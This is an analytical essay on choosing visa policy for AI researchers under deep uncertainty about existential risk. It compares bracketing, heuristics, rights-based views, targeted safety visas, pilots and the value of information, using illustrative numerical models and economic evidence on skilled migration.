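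Migration policy has something in common with each simulation. Within a few years, a government can find out how many researchers a programme attracts, which jobs they take and whether employers abroad lose them, so waiting for conclusive evidence before trying anything could keep it needlessly ignorant. But it may get no useful feedback about r until the outcome is settled. The third simulation also lets an agent take a loss from a mistake and return to the familiar field, whereas a government could not reverse human extinction by stopping visas if its programme had contributed to it.

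## Decide on the effects that can be judged and set the rest aside

Minimax regret, robust satisficing and similar rules all need some estimate of how a longer American lead affects existential risk. A government could instead judge visa policies by their effects on people such as migrants and workers, and set aside the effects it has no way to weigh. Donors already reason like this when they prefer bed nets to Make-A-Wish without asking how either charity would affect the world's population in 2300. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this habit into an exact rule, called bracketing, and offers two versions of it.

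### Whom each version leaves out

Both versions start with a representor, which is a set of probability assignments, and a list of beneficiaries, who may be individual people. The comparison between two options is determinate for a beneficiary if all the assignments agree on which option is at least as good for that beneficiary, and indeterminate if they disagree.

Bottom-up bracketing drops every beneficiary for whom the comparison is indeterminate and adds up the effects on the rest. Top-down bracketing first adds up the effects within groups, then keeps each group whose total gives a determinate comparison and that nobody else could join without making it indeterminate. If there are several such groups, an option wins only if it is better for at least one of them and worse for none.

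Take an illustrative case with four groups, each treated as a single beneficiary. The figures are the expected effects of the broad policy compared with no change, in arbitrary units of wellbeing:

| Group | Expected effect | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Migrants | +10 | Determinate |
| Workers in the receiving country | −1 | Determinate |
| People left behind | −2 to +4 | Indeterminate |
| Future people | −1,000 to +1,000 | Indeterminate |

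Bottom-up bracketing counts the migrants and the workers, for a total of +9. Top-down bracketing also counts the people left behind, because the total for all three groups is positive throughout its range of +7 to +13. Both versions leave out future people and favour the policy.

They can disagree when the effects on two groups are linked. Suppose the policy leads a company to merge its two research offices, and nobody knows in which country. The country that gets the merged office gains 20 and the other loses 32. One could reasonably put the probability that the office goes to the country receiving the migrants anywhere from 20 to 80 percent.

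| Group | Office in receiving country | Office in country of origin | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Workers in the receiving country | +20 | −32 | −21.6 to +9.6 |
| People left behind | −32 | +20 | −21.6 to +9.6 |
| All three groups | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Bottom-up bracketing now drops both the workers and the people left behind. Only the migrants remain, so it recommends the policy. Top-down bracketing keeps all three groups. Their total is −2 wherever the office goes, so it recommends against the policy.

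If the policy had no effect on future people, the bottom-up verdict would violate statewise dominance, the principle that one should choose an option if its total is better however the unknown facts turn out. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer the top-down version, which always keeps a ranking that holds on every assignment when everyone is counted.

Sometimes neither version gives an answer. Suppose the people left behind in the first table are certain to lose, but by anywhere from 2 to 15 units. Bottom-up bracketing has to include them, so its total runs from −6 to +7. Top-down bracketing produces two largest groups with opposite results, since the policy is good for migrants and workers together but bad for workers and people left behind together.

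### A defence of asking each person first

A third winner of the competition on cluelessness, who writes as Impartial Partially, defends bottom-up bracketing. On this view, altruistic reasons come from individual people. In the merger case, the migrants would object to being refused because it would certainly leave them worse off, while neither the workers nor the people left behind have a settled reason to object to admission. Top-down bracketing overrides the migrants' objection anyway, for the sake of a total.

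*Impartial Partially* supports this with a thought experiment from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Imagine infinitely many people, with exactly one at every whole-number level of wellbeing, positive and negative. If everyone's wellbeing rises by 100, there is still exactly one person at each level. Someone who looks only at the overall pattern sees no improvement, yet every person is much better off. The example suggests that we lose something important by pooling people before asking how each of them fares, though it doesn't prove that bottom-up bracketing is right.

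Mogensen replied that the verdict depends on how we identify people. In the merger case, suppose we call whoever lives in the country that loses its office "losers" and whoever lives in the other country "winners". The policy is then certain to leave the losers worse off by 32 and the winners better off by 20. Bottom-up bracketing has to keep both groups, so its total becomes −2 and it rejects the policy it had favoured, although only the labels have changed. A defender needs to explain why "workers in the receiving country" is a better description than "losers", and appealing to the importance of individuals isn't enough.

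### Rankings that form a circle

Both versions can rank three options in a circle. Suppose a government is comparing three visa programmes, and their effect on people left behind depends on whether universities in the country of origin expand. Any credence that they will expand is reasonable.

| Programme | Migrants | People left behind, if universities expand | People left behind, if they do not |
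|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Between A and B, the people left behind might do better under either, so the effects on them are set aside and A ranks higher because it is better for the migrants. B ranks above C for the same reason. But C is better than A for the people left behind in both cases, by 8 or 10, which outweighs the migrants' loss of 2. So A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A.

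Some philosophers think the meaning of "better than" rules out circular rankings. Kollin and colleagues reply that bracketing can be a theory of what to choose without being a theory of what is better. For a single choice among A, B and C, they suggest excluding an option only if some rival beats both that option and everything it beats. This rule permits all three but excludes a slightly worse copy of A.

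A series of choices causes more trouble. Suppose the government has A and will be offered a slightly worse copy of A, then B, then C. It foresees that if it still has A when C is offered, it will swap A for C. It prefers B to C, and the worse copy of A to B, so it takes the worse copy immediately, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first discarding every plan that includes a choice that is worse on all assignments when everyone counts. Only plans that end in B or C survive, and bracketing then picks B. The government must therefore choose B over the worse copy of A, even though bracketing ranks that copy above B when only those two are compared. Kollin and colleagues accept this reversal, but they are not confident that their rule is the best one, partly because it may undervalue gathering information.

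### Whether bracketing would guide a real decision

Visa decisions also affect who is born, which is a serious problem if the beneficiaries are individual people. Some happy people will exist only if the government adopts the policy, and others only if it does not. The policy appears to be better for the first group and worse for the second. If both groups have a clear stake, neither form of bracketing can yield a recommendation, because bottom-up bracketing requires adding up two enormous and opposite effects, and top-down bracketing results in large groups with conflicting interests.

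One solution is to treat regions of space and time as the beneficiaries. A particular square kilometre in the year 2300 may contain happy people under either policy, and nobody can say which policy makes it better, so we set it aside. But Clifton, who helped to develop bracketing, admits that places don't seem to matter morally in the way people do.

DiGiovanni, who also worked on the theory, said the prize-winning essay had moved him towards the bottom-up version. He would rather use moments of a person's life than whole lives, but he doubts that the versions with the best moral justification will guide action. Even a donation for bed nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and the balance is unclear. Impartial Partially argues that a theory should be silent when people's claims really conflict in this way. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it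 doesn't help a minister who has to decide.

A commenter raised a different worry about using whole lives. Someone can enjoy a snack by leaving broken glass in the ground, where it will probably cut a person a century later. The act also has unknown effects on the distant future. Because those effects could make the injured person's life better or worse overall, bracketing may leave that person out and count only the snack. Impartial Partially replied that duties not to injure people already rule out leaving the glass, and allowed that counting moments separately might also help.

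### Effects on migrants, workers and countries of origin

If effects on future people are set aside, the choice depends on evidence about people alive now. The largest measured effects are on the migrants themselves. In *Brain drain or brain gain?*, Batista, Han and colleagues (2025) review studies designed to separate the effects of skilled emigration from its causes, and report that highly skilled migrants often more than double their incomes. Top academic achievers from Ghana, New Zealand and three Pacific island countries earned on average $35,000 to $79,000 a year more after migrating, an increase of 53 to 600 percent. The economists Khanna and Morales put wages for computer scientists in the United States at 4 to 10 times those in India, or more, though this compares different people and probably overstates what one person gains by moving.

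The average effects on workers in the receiving country look small or positive. Caiumi and Peri (2026), in *Immigration's Effect on US Wages and Employment Redux*, calculate that immigration between 2000 and 2023 raised the wages of American-born workers without a college degree by 2.6 to 3.4 percent and had little effect on other groups. The gain came partly because many immigrants were graduates, whose work complements that of people without degrees. The estimate covers all immigration, so it is weak evidence about the few occupations that skilled visas affect most.

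Some people in those occupations lose. Bound, Khanna and Morales studied foreign computer scientists who came on H-1B visas during the internet boom of the 1990s. Slashdot's *H-1Bs Reduced Computer Programmer Employment By Up To 11%, Study Finds* quotes their estimate that the number of American computer scientists in 2001 was 6.1 to 10.8 percent lower as a result, and that wages would have been up to 5 percent higher without the visas. Some Americans moved into other professions, and the programme still raised the country's overall welfare.

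One H-1B lottery study, by Mahajan, Morales and colleagues (2025), found no evidence that winning firms displaced American-born graduates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on U.S. Labor Markets* (2025), an earlier version of the study found mixed effects on pay at firms with up to 100 employees. Among American-born graduates aged 40 or younger, those who had been at a winning firm for three years or more earned 5 percent less than their counterparts at losing firms, while those who had joined more recently earned 4 to 5 percent more.

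Countries of origin lose the people who leave, but the chance of leaving can also persuade others to train. Between 2000 and 2006 the United States gave more visas to foreign nurses, and 26,835 nurses moved there from the Philippines. Over the same years 113,775 people in the Philippines qualified as nurses, roughly four for each one who left. A study that tried to isolate the effect of the visas put the figure at nine. A 10 percent rise in what Indians earned in America increased information technology employment in India by 5.8 percent.

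Other countries did less well, at least at first. After Eastern European workers gained access to the rest of the European Union's labour market, the departure of graduates raised firms' labour costs by 7 percent and cut their productivity by 6 percent, though these losses faded as firms adjusted. In Italy, the emigration of young skilled people after a recession reduced the number of new companies. But each 1 percent rise in emigration from European countries led to 0.64 percent more patent applications in those countries within two years, probably because migrants passed on what they learned.

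It is hard to say how far this applies to AI researchers. David McKenzie, who helped write the review, warned on a World Bank blog that the gain depends on how fast a country can expand its training. Private colleges in the Philippines could add nursing places quickly, but a country whose medical schools have fixed quotas cannot replace the doctors who leave. A good doctoral programme in machine learning is probably closer to the second case. McKenzie notes that most of the evidence comes from large middle-income countries, so it may not apply to small or fragile ones. The evidence is more encouraging for India, where many migrant researchers come from. *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream* (Khanna and Morales, 2024) estimates that skilled migration raised the average welfare of workers in both India and the United States, though some workers lost.

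### What follows if existential risk is left out

Suppose each of the 10,000 people admitted under the illustrative broad policy gains $35,000 a year, the bottom of the range for top achievers. Together they gain $350 million a year. Everyone else combined would have to lose that much each year to cancel the gain. Little evidence suggests losses that large, although a small country that lost its only specialists might be an exception.

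On these grounds, the broad policy is clearly better than no change and much better than the targeted policy, which would admit only about 100 safety researchers. Leaving out existential risk therefore reverses the result under the worst-case rule and minimax regret, which both favor the targeted policy when that risk is included.

But existential risk still counts when future people are dropped, because a catastrophe in the next few decades would also kill the migrants and everyone else now alive. At r = 1 the broad policy raises the risk by 0.5 basis points. If a life is worth $10 million, close to the figures American agencies use, this costs each person $500 on average. At r = 5 the policy lowers the risk by 1.5 basis points, a benefit of $1,500 each. The migrants gain in both cases, so the comparison is determinate for them, but it is indeterminate for almost all of the other 8 billion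 people, and bottom-up bracketing therefore drops them.

Top-down bracketing gives the same verdict if we ignore anyone who clearly loses pay. If we count one year of extra income, we can add about 700,000 people to the migrants before the comparison becomes indeterminate, and we leave out the rest of humanity.

Critics find this unacceptable because the people left out have so much at stake. If the catastrophe is extinction, the broad policy adds 400,000 expected deaths at r = 1 and prevents 1.2 million at r = 5. It seems very odd to let the incomes of 10,000 people decide the policy. A defender can reply that refusing the visas is no safer, since refusing might lead to more deaths.

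This reply is weaker when the targeted policy is available, because that policy lowers risk at every r from 1 to 5. Compared with the targeted policy, the broad policy could raise risk by 1.2 basis points, or 960,000 expected deaths, and could lower it by only 0.4. Bracketing still picks the broad policy, because it sets aside the difference in risk, whose sign is uncertain, and counts the migrants' gains, which are certain. Someone who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe has good reason to reject that choice. But maximality permits the broad policy too, so a government that relies only on maximality would need another reason to object.

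DiGiovanni also doubts that a verdict from bracketing is as urgent as an ordinary one. He still cares about the effects it sets aside, and thinks they provide strong reasons on both sides. Impartial Partially compares this with a case in which an act saves one life and also has an even chance of doing enormous good or enormous harm. Most people would decide based on the one life, although they know the larger effect will not be zero. The comparison is only partly fair, because even odds are a justified estimate that the larger effects balance, and nobody has such an estimate for a visa policy.

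### Rules of thumb for people who cannot calculate

Bracketing is a theory about which option to choose, whereas Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, defend leaving out long-run effects as part of a sensible procedure for deciding. They start from two problems. People who are clueless about the long run may be unable to decide anything, and trying to work out the answer takes far too much thought, even for a trivial choice.

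Their solution is to separate substantive rationality, which concerns the act chosen, from procedural rationality, which concerns how someone chooses it. It can be procedurally rational to use a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores most of the available information, even if nobody can show that the resulting act is best. An official with hundreds of visa applications can reasonably check each applicant's qualifications and job offer without asking how the applicant will affect AI. Estimating that would take a lot of time and probably not improve the decisions.

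In *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, DiGiovanni questions whether a heuristic that works well locally will also work for the long-term future. We know that checking qualifications helps to identify good engineers because employers later see how well the engineers perform. Nobody has had similar feedback on which heuristics reduce existential risk. The defence therefore suits the official better than the government that writes the rules, because the government makes far fewer decisions and can spend years studying each one.

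### Rights and duties that do not depend on the sum

A government can also have reasons that don't come from adding up consequences. DiGiovanni has applied bracketing to moral theories. If impartial consequentialism can't rank two policies, a decision-maker sets it aside and uses other moral views to choose between them. Those views conflict strongly on migration.

In *Aliens and Citizens* (1987), Joseph Carens compares citizenship of a rich country to feudal privilege, because people inherit it and it greatly improves their chances in life. Michael Huemer, in *Is There a Right to Immigrate?* (2010), imagines a hungry man on his way to a market where people are willing to sell him food. Someone who stops him by force seriously wrongs him, and Huemer thinks a government does the same when it keeps out a migrant whom an employer wants to hire. On this view, the government needs a strong justification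 for exclusion, and a policy effect that might either raise or lower existential risk is a weak one.

Christopher Heath Wellman argues the opposite in *Immigration and Freedom of Association* (2008). He thinks citizens may refuse to admit newcomers, even for ordinary reasons, just as people may choose whom to marry and which clubs to join. David Miller argues in *Strangers in Our Midst* (2016) that governments owe more to their own citizens than to outsiders. A government that agrees with Miller would give less weight to a migrant's $35,000 and more to the 5 percent that some American graduates lost.

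There are also duties to the people migrants leave behind. In *Debating Brain Drain* (2015), Gillian Brock argues that a poor country may sometimes require the professionals it has trained to work there for a limited period before they emigrate. Michael Blake replies that a country may not stop people from leaving just because their skills are useful. Even if Brock is right, her argument applies mainly to doctors and teachers whose country paid for their training and badly needs them, and less to an AI researcher who trained abroad.

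None of these positions gives a government much reason to prefer safety researchers to other AI researchers, since both have the same claim to move and the same kind of ties to the country they leave. A duty to protect citizens from catastrophe would give it one, but to act on that duty, the government would again have to estimate how each group affects the risk.

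## Change the policy, or learn more, so that the sign is less in doubt

It is uncertain whether the broad policy raises or lowers existential risk, partly because it admits very different people on the same terms. A government could redesign the policy so that its effect depends less on r, the number of basis points of existential risk that each extra month of American lead removes. It could also try to find out what r is before committing to a policy.

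### Visas reserved for safety researchers

The targeted policy lowers risk at every r from 1 to 5 in the illustrative model, provided officials can recognise safety research. Recognising it is hard because much of it also has commercial uses. For example, researchers worried about safety did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. The same technique helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

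Officials could judge applicants by their job descriptions, but these are easy to rewrite. A list of approved employers is harder to game, although the companies with large safety teams also build the most powerful models. Britain's Global Talent visa relies on bodies such as the Royal Society to endorse applicants. A panel of safety researchers could do the same, but it might favour its members' friends and theories.

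Targeting safety researchers can lower risk even if officials make many honest mistakes. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers apply, 100 of them do safety research, and officials classify each applicant correctly 90 percent of the time. They admit 90 safety researchers and 90 of the other 900. Half of the visas go to people who don't do safety research, yet at r = 1 the policy still lowers risk by about 0.5 basis points, because in the model one extra safety researcher does much more good than one extra capabilities researcher does harm. The policy would raise risk only if officials misclassified more than about 37 percent of applicants. Deliberate relabelling is a more serious problem, because if every capabilities researcher learned to describe their work as safety, the targeted policy would become the broad one.

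People admitted to do safety research may later switch to capabilities research. A visa could require them to stay in safety research for three years, as the Conrad 30 programme does with medical work. Many foreign doctors who train in the United States on J-1 exchange visas must then go home for two years, but the programme waives this if they work for three years in an area that lacks doctors. In the model, even if half of the people admitted switched to capabilities research immediately, the policy would still lower risk by about 0.3 basis points at r = 1. Averages may mislead here, since one former safety researcher who founds a leading AI company could speed up AI more than all the others combined. A required term would also make people less likely to report a careless employer, because they could lose their visa.

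Britain already selects some skilled migrants by employer, though not for safety. Mishcon de Reya's *Sovereign AI Fund* reports that start-ups backed by the government's AI investment fund will get visa decisions within one working day and up to ten free visas for research staff. Recruits use existing routes such as the Skilled Worker visa, which generally requires a salary of at least £41,700, according to Lewis Silkin's *New sovereign venture fund offers immigration benefits for international AI talent* (2026). The scheme probably speeds up capabilities research, but a government could offer the same help to a list of safety organisations without creating a new visa.

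A private safety funder could pay for immigration lawyers without involving any government, much as the fund that Open Philanthropy supports pays organisations to increase the use of O-1 and J-1 visas. There is some demand for this. Kraus cites a 2021 survey in which 69 percent of AI researchers in the United States called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to good research. Legal help avoids both the difficulty officials have in judging research and the political downsides of lobbying. But it can't do much for junior people who don't qualify for a visa, and they may be the ones who need help most.

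### Keeping visa holders out of AI work

A government could admit skilled workers in general and forbid them to work on AI, rather than selecting safety researchers. Economists would object, because they run regressions almost every day and a regression is a simple form of machine learning. A cautious visa officer might therefore refuse an economist whose CV mentions regression.

Even fairly accurate officers would refuse many of the wrong people. If 500 of 10,000 applicants intend to work on frontier AI, and officers judge 90 percent of each group correctly, they refuse 450 of the 500, along with 950 people who had no such plans. An economist they admit could also join a technology company and help it earn the money for its next model.

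Some governments screen researchers by subject. Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires people from many countries to get a certificate before they study or do research in certain sensitive fields. Its purpose is to keep knowledge out of foreign weapons programmes, a narrower target than AI. A workable ban might apply only to people who help to train models above a certain size. That would exempt economists, but it would also miss anyone who invents better methods in small experiments.

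A ban would also leave the sign in doubt. If it kept out as many capabilities researchers as the broad policy admits, it would change risk by −1.6 + 0.4r basis points, which is a fall of 1.2 at r = 1 and a rise of 0.4 at r = 5. A company might also employ the same people in London instead. Critics have asked why a government willing to restrict migrants' AI work would not restrict everyone's. The practical reason is that it already controls which jobs visa holders may take.

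### Steering Chinese researchers to third countries

The United States could encourage other countries to recruit Chinese AI researchers, which would slow Chinese laboratories without adding people to American ones. One participant in a forum discussion had spent part of a summer on this idea. The ideal country would have an AI industry large enough to attract the researchers, but not so large that moving them there would defeat the purpose. It would also have to be welcoming to Chinese immigrants, with a government willing to change its rules. The participant thought Canada, Switzerland, France, Australia and Singapore were plausible, but ruled out Britain because Google DeepMind is there.

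Such schemes also attract people who would otherwise have worked in America. After Canada introduced a start-up visa in 2013, immigrants who had been living in the United States became 69 percent more likely to found a company in Canada, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 2023 Canada offered work permits to 10,000 holders of American H-1B visas, and applicants filled the quota within two days.

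The participant thought the idea's merit depended partly on whether slower AI overall matters more than the gap between the West and China. The illustrative model can express this trade-off. Suppose a scheme takes enough researchers from a country to delay its AI by a tenth of a month:

| Country that loses researchers | Change in risk | At r = 1 | At r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China only | −0.1r | −0.1 | −0.5 |
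| America only | −0.4 + 0.1r | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Both, with equal delays | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

A scheme that delays both countries equally leaves the lead unchanged, so its effect does not depend on r. This is an advantage, but it assumes that the researchers stop contributing to frontier AI once they have moved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in Zurich, and France has its own developer, Mistral. If the migrants join such companies, much of the delay disappears. If they found new ones, they add teams to the race, which usually makes it more dangerous.

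No existing scheme has this purpose. The European Commission's "Choose Europe" programme, announced in 2025 with €500 million over three years, is for researchers from every field and country. China's travel restrictions on AI specialists would also keep some of the most useful people at home.

### Admitting people and tightening security

Theft and copying weaken the case for the broad policy, because they reduce what extra researchers add to the lead. If they halve that gain, the policy lowers risk only when r is above 4, instead of 2. A government could therefore tighten security as it admits more people.

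*Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (Institute for Progress, 2025) makes eleven recommendations for both recruiting AI talent and improving national security. Kraus suggests that AI companies tighten their cybersecurity and vet the people they hire, perhaps with the government's help. The government could enforce this through the "deemed export" rule in American export law. Under that rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. This may require a licence, which the government could grant after a background check.

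People who failed the check could still take jobs in less sensitive parts of the industry, which would free others for frontier research. This arrangement therefore protects secrets but does not remove the effect on speed. It also does nothing about distillation. If r is below 2, the broad policy is harmful even with perfect security.

A government can also stop r from mattering by pairing the broad policy with the half-month safety review, which cancels the policy's effects on speed and the lead. But a later government could abolish the review in a week, while the researchers and what they had taught their colleagues would remain.

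### Pilots that expire

A trial of 1,000 visas would have a tenth of the broad policy's effect, if effects are proportional to size. In the illustrative range, it would add at most 0.05 basis points of risk and might remove 0.15. If the trial admitted applicants by lottery, researchers could follow the winners and losers and find out how many losers joined a rival's laboratory, the same employer abroad or no AI company. Studies of the H-1B lottery have mostly followed firms, so following applicants would be new. The results would also help show whether the broad policy raises or lowers risk, because it is more likely to lower risk if more of its migrants would otherwise have worked for a rival.

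Expiry dates have already produced useful evidence. Congress had raised the H-1B cap only temporarily, and the cap's sharp fall in 2004 made Glennon's study of offshoring possible.

Temporary programmes often last, however. Congress created the doctors' programme as a temporary measure in 1994 and has repeatedly extended it. Employers who benefit from a pilot will lobby to keep it, so the law should set in advance which results would justify renewal. Even a perfectly run pilot could show only where people work and what they do there, not how a future government will use its lead.

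### What it would be worth to know r

Information is valuable when it might change a choice. Suppose that r is equally likely to be 1 or 5:

- **Choosing now:** the average r is 3, so the targeted policy is best and changes risk by −0.9 basis points.
- **Choosing after learning r:** the government picks the targeted policy if r is 1 (−0.7) and the broad policy if r is 5 (−1.5). The average is −1.1.

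Knowing r therefore lowers the expected risk of catastrophe by 0.2 basis points, or 160,000 fewer expected deaths if the catastrophe is extinction. If r could only be 1 or 3, knowing it would not lower the risk, because the targeted policy is best at both values.

A real study could be wrong. Suppose it is right 75 percent of the time. When it reports that r is 5, the average r rises to 4, where the two policies are equally good. The study never gives the government a reason to switch, so it is worthless for this decision. A study that is right 90 percent of the time is worth 0.12 basis points.

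Learning r is valuable even if the starting odds are not even. If reasonable credences that r is 5 run from 10 to 90 percent, learning r for free is worth between 0.04 and 0.3 basis points. So even the maximality rule recommends learning r first, much as it recommended exploring over long periods in *The Learning Trap*. The government loses little by waiting if it adopts the targeted policy in the meantime.

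Several kinds of research could narrow the range for r:

- Companies' release records could show whether they shorten safety testing when a competitor catches up. This would be the most direct evidence, but companies keep much of it private.
- War games with former officials could test how leaders use a lead when advisers tell them that a system may be dangerous. Players know that nothing real is at stake, so they may be braver or more careful than they would be in office.
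- Specialists on China could study how its government reacted to earlier American recruitment drives, which bears on the danger that a longer lead would add.

None of this would reveal who will govern the United States when very capable AI is close, or how that government will behave with an unprecedented kind of lead. To judge forecasts about such unfamiliar situations, DiGiovanni proposes testing forecasting methods in fields where people have discovered decisive new considerations at different rates, and seeing which methods stay most accurate as the discoveries become more frequent. Because the results would come from better understood fields, they could guide forecasts of r but not check them.

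### Planning for many futures at once

When research can't narrow the range in time, a government can plan for all of it. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation described the method that Mogensen and Thorstad examined, now called robust decision making. Analysts work roughly like this:

1. They list the policies, the uncertain quantities and the results that would count as failure.
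2. They run each policy through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different values.
3. They search the results for the combinations of conditions under which a policy fails.
4. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions, often by adding warning signs to watch for and actions that follow when the signs appear.
5. They run the revised policy through the same scenarios.

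*Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change for water management agencies in the American West* (2010), by Lempert and David Groves, examines the long-term water plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies an area east of Los Angeles. It finds that the plan could become very expensive if rainfall fell sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the local groundwater. Letting the agency adapt the plan over time eliminated 72 percent of the high-cost results. A further version eliminated more than 80 percent by expanding groundwater storage and water recycling early, monitoring supply and demand, and adding conservation and storm-water capture if shortages were on the way.

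A small example with visas shows how the method works. Let r be 1, 3 or 5, let the broad policy add either a quarter or half a month to the lead, and let its safety benefit q be either 0.5 or 1. Of the twelve resulting scenarios, the broad policy raises risk in seven, lowers it in four and makes no difference in one. It fails whenever r is 1, and nearly always fails when it adds only a quarter of a month to the lead. The targeted policy lowers risk in all twelve, if its own contribution to the lead varies in proportion to the broad policy's. But the broad policy lowers risk more in the two scenarios where r is 5 and it adds half a month to the lead.

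This suggests starting with the targeted policy and opening visas to all AI researchers only if two conditions are met. One might be a law that requires companies to use part of any lead to work on safety, and the other might be evidence that rivals can no longer copy new models within a few months.

The water agency can measure its groundwater every year, but nobody can measure r, and a law on safety is only an indirect sign of it. The agency also usually has years to respond to a drought, whereas a government might see the sign too late to act on it if AI progress accelerated suddenly. The government could stop issuing visas, but the people already admitted would have done much of their work.

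### Whether learning helps at all

DiGiovanni allows that someone could accept much of his argument about cluelessness and still favour a cautious option, such as saving resources until the situation is clearer. But he doubts that this escapes the problem, because any real attempt to build capacity, whether by saving money, training people or doing research, also has side effects that we understand only vaguely and that may matter more than the intended benefit.

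In one of his examples, a person spends an evening looking for interventions robust to unforeseen consequences instead of thinking about ethics. The search makes some strategies more salient, and the person later tries one that is worse than what they would have done otherwise. Similarly, a government office that tracks AI researchers to study visa policy builds up a list of them, which a later government could use to drive them away.

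Looking for a policy with a clear sign can also raise risk, even if the search succeeds. Suppose a government will adopt the broad policy if it does no research, and the targeted one if it searches. At r = 1 the search lowers risk by 1.2 basis points, but at r = 5 it raises risk by 0.4, because the government gives up the better policy. Under maximality, the government therefore has no reason to prefer searching to not searching. Learning r avoids this problem, because the government then picks whichever policy is better.

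Learning can also backfire by widening a range of credences, an effect called dilation that K. Kirdan mentions in the EA Forum discussion. Suppose a bet wins $12 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $10 if it lands tails, so it is worth $1 on average. Someone's credence that a longer American lead would help runs from 10 to 90 percent. A colleague who knows how the coin landed and whether the lead would help offers to reveal only whether the two match, with heads matching a lead that helps and tails matching one that doesn't. Whatever the colleague says, the person's credence in heads will then run from 10 to 90 percent, and the bet's expected value from −$7.80 to +$9.80. A cautious person who would refuse a bet with that range has a reason to pay not to hear the answer.

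Deciding in advance solves this particular puzzle, because a plan to take the bet whatever the colleague says is worth $1 at every credence. A government can also write down what it will do in response to each possible result before it commissions a study.

*The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that information can have negative value for someone who has not thought of some possibilities, because that person may misread it. Even information that officials understand correctly can lead them to a worse policy. Suppose they learn that r is 5 and switch to the broad policy, but have never heard of distillation, which halves what either policy adds to the lead. The broad policy then lowers risk by only 0.25 basis points, while the targeted policy would have lowered it by 0.85.

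Ben West (2026) is more hopeful in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*. West treats unawareness as a lack of time to work out what one's knowledge implies, and argues that people can then estimate how much they are missing and use the estimate to decide how long to keep thinking. This account fits distillation quite well, since officials could have worked out that rivals might train on a model's outputs. It fits r less well, because some of the relevant facts, such as the next president's views on AI, do not exist yet.

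*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* gives the most direct defence of building capacity. In it, Vinding recommends improving estimates and saving flexible resources. He argues that new considerations have overturned many specific large-scale plans but comparatively few modest efforts like these, and that reserves are useful because people may discover something new. He also cites long-term studies in which adults' core values stay fairly stable, so people who save now will probably still want to do good later. DiGiovanni replied in the comments that none of this deals with the large side effects. Vinding agreed that such effects are likely, but said they only weaken the case for one option over another and need not eliminate it. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that Clifton was also unconvinced and shares DiGiovanni's worry about vague ranges, though the essay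 made him consider looking for cases where Vinding's method might still favour one option.

Vinding's case is stronger for a study of visas than for saving money in general, because a small team can study r without recruiting a movement or announcing a race. But the study's benefit is also small. If it is worth 0.2 basis points, a harmful side effect of the same size would cancel it, and DiGiovanni need only show that such a side effect is plausible. Publishing the results could produce one, for example by persuading Chinese leaders that Washington intends to use its lead against them. The government could reduce that danger by keeping the findings confidential, but it would then lose the criticism that might reveal a mistake.

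Timing also limits this option. A commenter on Vinding's essay pointed out that waiting can make a task much easier as technology improves, but the chance to act may disappear in the meantime. AI systems may make research on r far quicker by 2029, but by then they may also do so much of the work on new models that it hardly matters which researchers a country admits.
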